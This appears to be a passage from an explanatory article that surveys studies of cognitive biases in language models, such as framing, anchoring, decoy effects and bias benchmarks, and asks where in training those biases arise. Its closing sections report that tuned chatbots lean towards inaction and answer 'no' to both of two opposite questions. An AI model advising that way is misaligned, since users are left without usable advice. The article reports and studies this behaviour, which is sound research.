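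Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at a temperature of 0. Their answers differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 matched groups. This rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lowest rate was 21.6%, for Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

The answer switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of groups. In 98.1% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 cases went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two changes account for 92% of the total, so when the answer changed, loss wording nearly always made the advice less favourable to taking the risk.

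In the disease problem, loss wording has the opposite effect and makes the gamble more attractive. There it describes both options, including a sure loss that people want to avoid. In the advice questions, it describes only the risky plan and not the alternative of doing nothing. A closer human parallel is how people rated the basketball player lower when they read about his missed shots. The models shifted in the same direction, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 32.4%.

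The loss wording may also have hinted at the user's doubts about the plan, which the coin-toss test described earlier could have checked.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by stating the probabilities in one standard form. In the startup example, both versions became one sentence giving the 60% chance of a good outcome and the 40% chance of not getting one. They tested this on three models with 32 of the scenarios, reworded to sound more conversational. The rate of changed advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

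This drop was almost inevitable. Once the gain and loss versions have become the same sentence, the model is answering one prompt twice, and any remaining changes come from variation between runs. In the same experiment, repeated runs of an identical prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time. Standardising probabilities is still a practical fix, because a developer can do it before sending the question to the model, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

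Telling a model to ignore the frame is a better test of the model itself. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work out both probabilities and disregard positive or negative phrasing, the advice still changed in 22.8% of pairs.

### The same money by two routes

Money makes it easy to check that two descriptions are equivalent. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory:

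- You have been given $1,000. Choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Suppose people start with either $1,000 or $2,000 and choose between a sure option that leaves them with $1,500 and a gamble that leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Most people take the sure option when they start with $1,000, because it is then a gain of $500, and the gamble when they start with $2,000, because the sure option is then a loss of $500.

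The value function introduced earlier reproduces this switch, again without adjusting the probabilities. The sure gain has a value of about 237 and the gamble on gains about 218. For losses, the sure option has a value of about −534 and the gamble about −491, so the gamble ranks higher. The switch comes from treating the gift as a new starting point. Someone who applied the same curve to the final sums would value $1,500 at about 624 and the gamble at about 620, and would take the sure money both times.

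Bini and colleagues put both choices in one prompt, told the model to treat them separately, and repeated this 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. In every run, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern of taking the sure option when the choice was worded as a gain and the gamble when it was worded as a loss, so their answers were inconsistent within a single session. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every run. The uniformity across runs is less impressive than it looks because the temperature was low. An answer with a 90% chance at a temperature of 1 would appear in about 99 of 100 runs at 0.5.

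Another of their questions offered a 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100. Ignoring the slight curvature of the value function, a chooser should accept if its loss-aversion ratio λ is below 1.1. Claude 3 Opus refused the bet in 66% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. GPT-4 accepted every time, so it showed almost no sign of loss aversion, even though it showed the human framing pattern.

### Human preferences, better beliefs

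These questions were part of a set of sixteen, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Belief questions usually have a correct answer. For example, one asks whether a large or a small hospital will have more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions but mostly correct answers to all ten belief questions.

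Bini and colleagues found a similar contrast across twelve models. The newer large models gave human-like answers to preference questions 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and correct answers to belief questions 41 points more often. Larger models also answered belief questions correctly 24 points more often than smaller ones. On preference questions, larger models were 33 points less likely to give the answer consistent with expected utility theory and 22 points more likely to give the human-like answer, though the 22-point difference was not statistically significant.

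The evidence that larger models have more human-like preferences is therefore weaker than the evidence that newer models do. The claim about size also rests on only six questions and some uncertain size labels. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although they list no parameter count for GPT-4o and only an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued in later models.

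The models make human mistakes about money but not about hospitals, which suggests they don't simply reproduce the most common human answer. They could still be imitating human writing, since it also contains correct solutions to statistical puzzles.

Attempts to correct the preferences had little success. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility theory raised the share of recommended answers to preference questions by only about 4 points. For three questions based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues then added a summary of the 1979 paper and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of recommended answers fell by about 29 points compared with the investor instruction alone. Yechiam and Tarabeih had found that reports of human bias can make a model more likely to show that bias, and the same thing happened here, even though the prompt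 warned against the mistakes.

### Framing and ordinary prompt sensitivity

Language models also respond to changes that have nothing to do with gains and losses. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to a prompt's format can substantially alter a model's performance, even when the meaning stays the same. Jones and Steinhardt found an extreme case in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 32.9% of 164 programming problems, but only 2.4% to 10.6% when an unrelated, useless function came before the problem, and it usually copied a line from that function. The framing effect inspired this test, but the test added irrelevant text rather than describing the same outcome in different words.

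A model's sensitivity to wording changes that don't alter the meaning can badly distort a measured framing gap. Suppose a model chooses the safe option 80% of the time in one gain version of a problem and 60% in another that means the same thing. Two equivalent loss versions give 55% and 35%. The average gap is 25 points, but a researcher who had written only one version of each could have reported a gap as small as 5 points (60 minus 55) or as large as 45 (80 minus 35).

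Every study of framing needs to measure how much answers change across repeated runs of the same prompt and across rewordings that keep the same frame. The difference between gain and loss wording should be larger than both of these changes.

Zhang and colleagues found that, under conversational wording, repeated runs of the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time, so chance variation explains only a small part of the effect. Advice changed at similar rates under the original wording (36.8%) and the conversational wording (34.2%). The framing effect therefore persists after rewording, but these rates don't show how often rewording alone changes the advice. Their benchmark has a neutral version that, like the gain version, states the chance of success. Comparing those two versions would have given a rough estimate of the effect of rewording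 alone, but the main results compare only gain with loss.

Chandramouli and Gernand tested rewording more directly by adding two paraphrases of each original scenario. Without cards, the gap in safe choices between the gain and loss frames varied across the three versions by 7 points in the most stable model and 50 in the least stable. A 50-point variation means that, under at least one frame, the share of safe choices differed by at least 25 points between versions with the same meaning. For that model, paraphrasing a scenario could matter as much as gain and loss wording does for people. With cards, the gap varied by at most 12 points in four models, but by 35 to 48 points in GPT-4o-mini.

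However, ordinary sensitivity to meaningless rewording would not obviously favour the human direction. If it explained the whole gap, some models should have chosen the safe option more often under loss wording. All six chose it less often, which would happen only once in 64 times if each model were independently and equally likely to shift in either direction. The true chance is higher, since three of the models come from OpenAI and all six probably learned from similar text. Still, ordinary sensitivity gives more reason to doubt the exact size of the gap than its existence.

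### How close the match is

Models that answer directly generally shift their choices in the same direction as people. They chose the safe option more often under gain wording across four topics, and three of the four leading models in Bini and colleagues' study switched on the money pair as people do. However, Llama 3 70B did not switch, some of Payne's stories produced gaps in the opposite direction, and Ge and colleagues (2026) found that the frame had little effect on reasoning models.

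Models match people much less closely in the size of the effect, and percentage points understate the difference. A share near 100% has little room to rise, so the same gap in percentage points can reflect a stronger effect there than in the middle of the scale. Measuring the effect as the push from the frame in the earlier logistic formula corrects for this. That push was about 0.45 for people in the pooled studies.

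Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 27 points looks similar to the human gap, but moving between 97% and 70% requires a push of about 1.3. The push is about 1.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 for both Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so their results don't give a finite estimate. The smallest push is still nearly three times the pooled human figure. Part of the difference may come from pooling people who differ from one another, which makes the push look weaker than it is for each person.

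The exaggeration is also relevant to the imitation objection. In the pooled studies, people chose the safe option about 63% of the time under gain wording and 41% under loss wording. A model that accurately predicted their answers would do the same, but GPT-4.1 chose it 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. Its answers look more like the textbook summary of the experiment, in which people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses, than like a sample of participants' answers. The models may have learned the summary better than the data, or later training may have turned a mild human tendency into a near-certain answer.

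## Anchoring, decoys and large test batteries

Gain and loss wording shifts models' choices in the same direction as people's, usually by more. Models match people less consistently on other biases. A few of these biases hardly appear in models, and some go in the opposite direction.

### Two tests of anchoring

In an early test, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3. They needed a quantity that GPT-3 could estimate but not recall, so they used the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols instead of classic questions such as the number of African countries. GPT-3 had to complete a few lines of computer code that set a variable to some number, the anchor, and then gave the length of a string. The average estimate was 41.5 after a small anchor (10 to 29) and 41.3 after a large one (71 to 90).

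In another version, the code first showed a different string with its correct length. The effect then reversed, with GPT-3 estimating 45.8 on average after a short example and 42.0 after a long one.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found a strong anchoring effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 62 questions from an online forecasting game, which Yasseri and Reher had already used to study people. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday at 1 pm. Every prompt included a starting fact, such as last Sunday's temperature of 68°F. Some prompts added a low hint, such as a prediction of 60°F from Tom, who works for the company behind the game, and others added a high hint, such as Sally's prediction of 76°F. Each model answered each version 30 times.

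Their anchoring index is the gap between the median estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, which was a little over a third for the wheel of fortune. GPT-4 averaged 0.45, while people scored 0.61 on the same questions. The effect on GPT-4 varied widely with the type of hint. Based on the mean shifts that Lou and Sun list, its answers moved by about 25% of the distance between the hints when these were facts, such as last week's highest and lowest share price, and by about 88% when they were predictions like Tom's and Sally's.

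The task could explain much of why GPT-3's results differed. In computer code, a number stored in one variable usually has no bearing on the length of a string in the next line, and GPT-3 had seen a lot of code. It also never had to compare the anchor with the answer, whereas people did compare the number on the wheel with theirs. The reversed effect may simply be a contrast effect, because a string of 50 symbols looks long beside one of 20.

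The results also depend on the model. On questions with a relevant starting fact, Lou and Sun found 11 cases where answers shifted against the hints. Nine came from GPT-3.5, the weakest of their three models. Its answers varied more from run to run, which can hide an effect. Since neither team tried the other's task, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the model.

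### When the anchor is a hint

Tom's forecast is relevant to the question, so following it need not be a bias. Someone who knows only last Sunday's temperature, and trusts a forecast just as much, could reasonably answer 64°F after hearing from Tom and 72°F after hearing from Sally. That person would have an anchoring index of 0.5 without being biased. GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this when it received both predictions. On a question with the same figures as the Ottawa example, it answered 68.5 on average with both predictions and 68 with neither.

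Prompts that told GPT-4 to ignore the expert's answer give better evidence of a bias, because following the answer is then a mistake. The model's estimates still moved by about 89% of the distance between the predictions, so the instruction had no effect.

Lou and Sun also report no consistent anchoring on eight questions with an "irrelevant" hint, but "irrelevant" describes the starting fact rather than the second hint. One of these questions asked how many upvotes a forum post would get, and the starting fact was the forum's number of subscribers. The second hint gave the lowest or highest number of upvotes among the last ten posts, which a forecaster would want to know. The study therefore shows that models rely heavily on advice, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to meaningless numbers.

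Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, came closer to the original experiment. In one of their tests, a marketing manager decides what share of a resource to spend on promoting a new service. In the biasing version, the manager is first asked whether he or she intends to allocate more than 87%, a number the researchers' software had generated separately from the story. Most of their 20 models moved towards the anchor. But the models could not know where the number came from, and a person who asks about 87% seems to think it plausible. A cleaner test would describe the wheel or the dice in the prompt.

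### Four effects of a third option

The beer decoy described earlier is one of several ways a third option can change a choice between two others. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a fast laptop, which scores 70 for speed and 40 for battery life, and a long-lasting one, which scores 40 for speed and 70 for battery life.

| Third laptop (speed, battery) | Effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 (worse than the fast laptop on both) | Attraction | More shoppers choose the fast laptop |
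| 60, 30 (the same decoy) | Repulsion | More shoppers choose the long-lasting laptop |
| 72, 38 (almost the same as the fast laptop) | Similarity | The newcomer takes buyers mainly from the fast laptop |
| 100, 10 (an extreme version of the fast laptop) | Compromise | The fast laptop, now in the middle, gains buyers |

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models and found all four context effects, including attraction (the ordinary decoy effect) and repulsion (its opposite). However, the models' overall pattern of effects differed somewhat from people's. Because users mostly want advice, Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, which also depended on the context.

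The similarity effect is weak evidence of a bias, because shoppers who want speed will divide between two nearly identical fast laptops even if each shopper's preferences are consistent. The compromise effect could come from a sensible guess that the range on sale reflects what buyers need. Attraction and repulsion are harder to justify, since adding a laptop that is worse than another on both attributes gives shoppers no obvious reason to change their minds about the other two. The same decoy can't make the laptop that beats it both more and less popular at once, so a model that shows both effects must be responding to something else that varies, perhaps the decoy's exact position.

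### How a bias score works

To compare many biases, researchers need a common scale. Malberg and colleagues pair each biasing prompt with a neutral one that is otherwise as similar as possible. Let a be the model's answer to the neutral prompt, b its answer to the biasing prompt, and y a reference point such as the anchor. In slightly simplified form, the score is

(|a − y| − |b − y|) / (the larger of |a − y| and |b − y|).

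Suppose the anchor is 90% and a model allocates 50% after the neutral prompt and 70% after the biasing one. The distances to the anchor are 40 and 20 percentage points, so the score is (40 − 20)/40, or 0.5. A score of 1 means the model moved all the way to the anchor, 0 means it ended up just as far from the anchor as before, and a negative score means it ended up farther away.

The division can be misleading because a smaller shift can get a higher score. A model that moves from 80% to 90% scores 1 for a shift of ten percentage points, while a model that moves from 10% to 50% scores 0.5 for a shift of forty.

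Another problem is that Malberg and colleagues compare models on unsigned bias scores, which make an erratic model look more biased than a consistent one. They included a baseline that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero on each bias, because shifts towards and away from the reference point cancelled out. With the signs removed, the baseline averaged 0.54, while the 20 real models scored between 0.32 and 0.41.

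### What the large batteries found

The Malberg test set contains 30,000 pairs of prompts, covering 30 biases in 200 management situations. Scores are signed, and a positive score means a shift in the human direction. The average scores were 0.41 for the framing effect, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Models differed widely. Loss aversion was about zero in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.62 in GPT-4o and 0.73 in WizardLM-2 8x22B. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. There were no human participants, so we can't tell from the scores whether models are more or less biased than people. Other researchers have since reused the set, including in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which looks for the origin of the biases in training.

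Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, made 25 variants of each and presented every variant at five levels of detail. They ran some models at several temperatures and collected about 2.9 million answers in total. They classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, rather than comparing pairs of prompts. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

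Without a neutral prompt, this method cannot separate a bias from other reasons for the same answer. In one example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or accept an 80% chance of gaining 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The researchers count taking the certain coins as a sign of loss aversion, but someone who merely dislikes risk would take them too. A model that guesses will also pick the "biased" option some of the time, which may partly explain the poor results of small models.

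Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 39% at 7 billion and 31% at 32 billion, but was still 31% at 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between bias and either model size or general ability. Bini and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on whether a question concerned beliefs or preferences.

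Some of this disagreement arises because the tests count different things as bias. One of Knipper and colleagues' framing examples compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of the patients survive, so anyone who does the subtraction avoids the bias. The disease problem has no correct answer that arithmetic can find. If larger models are only better at arithmetic, they will do better on the surgeon example but remain just as sensitive to gain and loss wording.

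Results in finance are also mixed. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans put 25 investment questions to 48 models, once in a neutral form and once in a biasing form. For example, a bond was described as having either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it, and models recommended investments more readily under the positive wording. Newer models showed less framing and anchoring than older ones but much stronger loss aversion, so improvement on one bias is weak evidence of improvement on another.

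### Existing policies and new ones

People often want stronger reasons to change something than to leave it alone, a tendency called status quo bias. In Malberg and colleagues' tests, this bias was strongly negative on average, meaning the models preferred change. The disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, was also strongly negative on average.

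A later experiment found the opposite. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović wrote 24 dilemmas about climate policy and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. In one, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would cut their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

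In 28,800 answers, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% for new ones. The odds of that advice were on average 7.5 times higher for an existing plan. Two newer models showed the same pattern, and differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. But advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of the bias.

The preference may be partly reasonable, because an existing policy has already won somebody's approval and repealing it has drawbacks of its own. The reversal between the two studies is harder to explain. Malberg and colleagues asked older models to act as managers, while Wynes and colleagues asked chatbots for policy advice, and human writing may well favour change in business more than in law. Whatever the reason, a score for "status quo bias" on one set of topics doesn't predict behaviour on another.

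### Errors people don't make

On psychology tests, models can make mistakes that people typically don't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic reasoning tasks, ten times each, and separated the known human error on each task from other wrong answers. One task was the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk.

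| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 3% | 70% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 0% | 38% | 42% |

Only about a fifth of the wrong answers matched the human bias. The rest included arithmetic errors and faulty logic. On an easier version of one task, Bard correctly identified the two letters it had to turn over to check a rule about stamps, but its final answer included only one. Easier versions help people, but they generally didn't help the models, except on one problem about medical testing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models were more familiar with the classic versions from training.

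The models also gave different answers to the same problem on different runs. Some of that variation comes from random sampling, and researchers would miss similar variation in people because they usually ask each person only once. The errors unlike those people make are more striking, but they come from tasks with correct answers and from 2023 models, so they don't contradict the evidence that models respond to gain and loss wording.

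### A comparison with doctors

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro on ten biases that affect medical decisions. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that Wang and Redelmeier told the models to answer as 500 clinicians, each with a specialty, level of experience, gender and workplace. For each clinician, the models were given two versions of every case.

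GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. That 63-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap found among real doctors in earlier studies of a similar case. The order of the facts also affected which diagnoses GPT-4 considered. It always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26% of the time when the case began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

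The exception was base-rate neglect, the mistake of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly in 94% of answers for a common disease and 93% for a rare one, whereas doctors often struggle with this problem. Gemini's results differed from GPT-4's. It showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and it became less likely to order a test when someone pressed for it, whereas people tend to give in.

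The 500 clinicians were all the same model with different instructions, so the sample was less varied than it looks, and none of their characteristics made a significant difference to the biases. The human figures come from separate studies, so the doctors and GPT-4 did not get identical cases. Even so, a gap nearly twice as large is hard to explain by small differences in the text.

### What the mismatches mean for copying

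If GPT-4 imitated doctors accurately, its framing gap should have been near 34 points, especially since the prompt asked it to act as a doctor. Its gap was larger, and as with the disease problem, the exaggerated effect looks more like a textbook description of the bias than a sample of answers from real people.

When a model makes errors that people don't, this is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because a model that copied people badly would make such errors too. The way errors change as models improve is more informative. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a study by Hagendorff and colleagues that tested models on trick questions. Small models gave odd answers, larger ones gave the intuitive wrong answer that people tend to give, and GPT-4 was mostly right. If the models had only become better at copying a typical person, GPT-4 would have made the intuitive mistake. However,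 GPT-4 could also have learned the correct answers from human writing.

Biases that run opposite to people's are the hardest to explain as simple copying of human text. Text by people who give in to pressure should not teach a model to resist it, so Gemini's reluctance to order the requested test probably has another source, perhaps training against needless or unsafe advice. That wouldn't make the reluctance a preference about patients, since a trained reflex or an arithmetic error can also differ from human behaviour without any concern for the outcome.

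## Where in training the biases arise

Gemini's tendency not to order a medical test under pressure might come from training against unsafe advice, but its answers alone can't show whether it does. To find out where a bias comes from, researchers compare versions of a model with different training.

Where in training a bias arises matters for the imitation objection. A bias present at the end of pretraining probably came from human writing. After pretraining, developers often have people rate a model's answers and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated kinds of answers more common. A bias that first appears at this stage may reflect what raters and developers rewarded. The effects of the two stages are hard to separate completely, because instruction tuning also uses answers that people wrote and later training may only bring out a bias the model already had.

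### Before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the decoy effect and two other biases in three pretrained models (OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5 and Mistral 7B) and in versions of those models that had received further training.

The certainty effect is a tendency to favour an outcome because it is certain. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If both chances are multiplied by four, the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and most people switch to the $3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number can't change which option is better.

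Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, since the transparent gems could all be rubies. But the conclusion is true, which makes the argument easy to accept.

The bias score is the share of responses that give the target answer when the biasing feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. For the certainty effect, the target is the smaller prize, so a score of 0.67 means the model chose it 67 percentage points more often when it was certain. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the score is how much more often the model gave it when common knowledge supported it than when the argument was about invented things. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after further training.

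| Bias | GPT-3 to DaVinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, favouring the dearer product | −0.15, −0.02 | 0.02, −0.18 | 0.03, 0.24 |
| Decoy, favouring the cheaper product | −0.17, 0.08 | −0.15, 0.20 | −0.05, −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

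The certainty and belief scores rose in all three families, although T5's rise on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 in one decoy test because it chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy. Adding a decoy couldn't raise that share, and the model sometimes chose the decoy instead, which had an even higher price.

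A model that ignored the content of the options would score about zero for bias, so a score near zero doesn't show that a pretrained model was free of the bias. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time. Belief bias in the GPT models rose with their accuracy at logic, perhaps because a model must be able to follow an argument before its beliefs can interfere. The pretrained and tuned models also needed different scoring methods. Itzhak and colleagues read the tuned models' written answers, but they compared the probabilities of the possible answers for the pretrained models, which tended to reply with more questions.

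Mistral's results suggest that some of the bias was there before tuning. When the prompt began with examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, the pretrained version's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so the same may not be true of them.

Later training can also weaken biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites Hagendorff and colleagues' finding that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

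### Swapping the tuning data

If tuning mostly brings out biases learned in pretraining, models with the same pretraining should have similar biases even when their tuning data differ. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using T5-11B and the open model OLMo-7B.

OLMo's developers tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's developers used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. The tuned models had certainty effect scores with opposite signs, −0.13 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5. Either the pretraining or the tuning data could explain the difference.

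To separate them, the researchers tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the numbers that training adjusts. They scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases, including the 30 in the Malberg test set. The table gives average scores for three of the biases, followed by the scores of the two models that the original developers had tuned.

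| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan | Original OLMo | Original T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |

Swapping the tuning datasets did not swap the signs of the certainty scores, as it should have if the data had caused the opposite scores. OLMo averaged −0.07 on T5's data, and T5 averaged 0.07 on OLMo's. But these averages are noisy. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, a range as wide as the original gap between OLMo and T5.

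The framing effect is a clearer example of a bias that depends more on the pretrained model than on the tuning data. Changing the tuning data moved the average score by 0.05 for OLMo and 0.02 for T5, while scores differed by roughly 0.4 between the two pretrained models. All six OLMo models scored 0.32 or higher, and all six T5 models scored 0.29 or lower.

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky listed each model's 32 scores in what they call a bias vector. Each vector is a point in space, and models with similar biases are close together. With only the certainty and framing averages, for example, OLMo on Tulu-2 is the point (0.00, 0.52). It is 0.09 away from OLMo on Flan, which has the same pretraining, but 0.40 away from T5 on Tulu-2, which has the same tuning data.

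With all 32 biases, the pattern is the same but much weaker. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. Grouping by tuning data gave 1.24 and 1.28. The silhouette score summarises how well a grouping fits. For each model it takes

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b),

where a is the average distance to models in its own group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. A score of 1 would mean tight, widely separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The averages were 0.104 for pretraining, 0.028 for tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore predicts a model's biases better than tuning data does, but neither predicts them well.

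Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern, with silhouette scores of 0.096 when grouped by pretraining and 0.014 when grouped by tuning data. This is weak support, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so grouping by pretraining would score highest one time in ten even if pretraining made no difference.

### What the swap leaves open

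The experiment may underestimate the effect of tuning. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set added to them. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models gained at least 85% as much as the original models on a test of general knowledge, but they didn't always have the same biases. T5 scored 0.11 on the framing effect after this lighter tuning on Flan, while the version its developers had fully tuned scored 0.44, higher than the original OLMo. The clear framing gap between the two pretrained models may therefore depend on the lighter method.

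OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as in pretraining text, so the swap shows that something about the pretrained model matters but can't isolate the effect of the text. Both models are small and old by current standards, and neither went through the long reinforcement learning that newer models receive.

Biases that closely resemble people's still most likely come from human writing, since it supplies nearly everything a model learns in pretraining. If so, they would be hard to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce social bias by balancing a dataset, but that cognitive biases are harder to correct because they are "pervasive in language".

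### Advice to do nothing

Later training appears to have created two biases that affect moral advice. One is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, which Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

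The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call instead of helping. A model that answers "no" to both has advised against both options.

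Asking both questions separates the two biases. Suppose a model says "no" to leaving the call 80% of the time and "no" to staying on it 60% of the time. It favours staying in 80% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. The average of 60% shows a mild preference for inaction, while the 40-point difference comes from the tendency to say "no".

Cheung and colleagues then compared the models with 474 new participants on reworded dilemmas. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers changed relatively little with the wording. In an earlier abstract, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" tendency. A third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models again showed both biases, but people showed neither.

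The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes/no biases, while the version with only pretraining had neither, nor did Centaur. All three share the same pretraining, so this comparison is more direct evidence about later training than the differences between OLMo and T5. But it covers only one family of models, and a pretrained model can again appear unbiased because it answers erratically. Centaur's results make that explanation less likely, since it had been further trained to answer experimental questions.

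Dolan quotes Maier's explanation that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. This could happen if people rate each answer separately. A rater may find a cautious "no" sensible without knowing that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question, so the ratings can't penalise the contradiction.

### Is the lean towards "no" general?

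Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also concludes that the five models he tested lean towards "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. People, by contrast, tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun asked the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts. Some prompts offered two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that a clause was valid.

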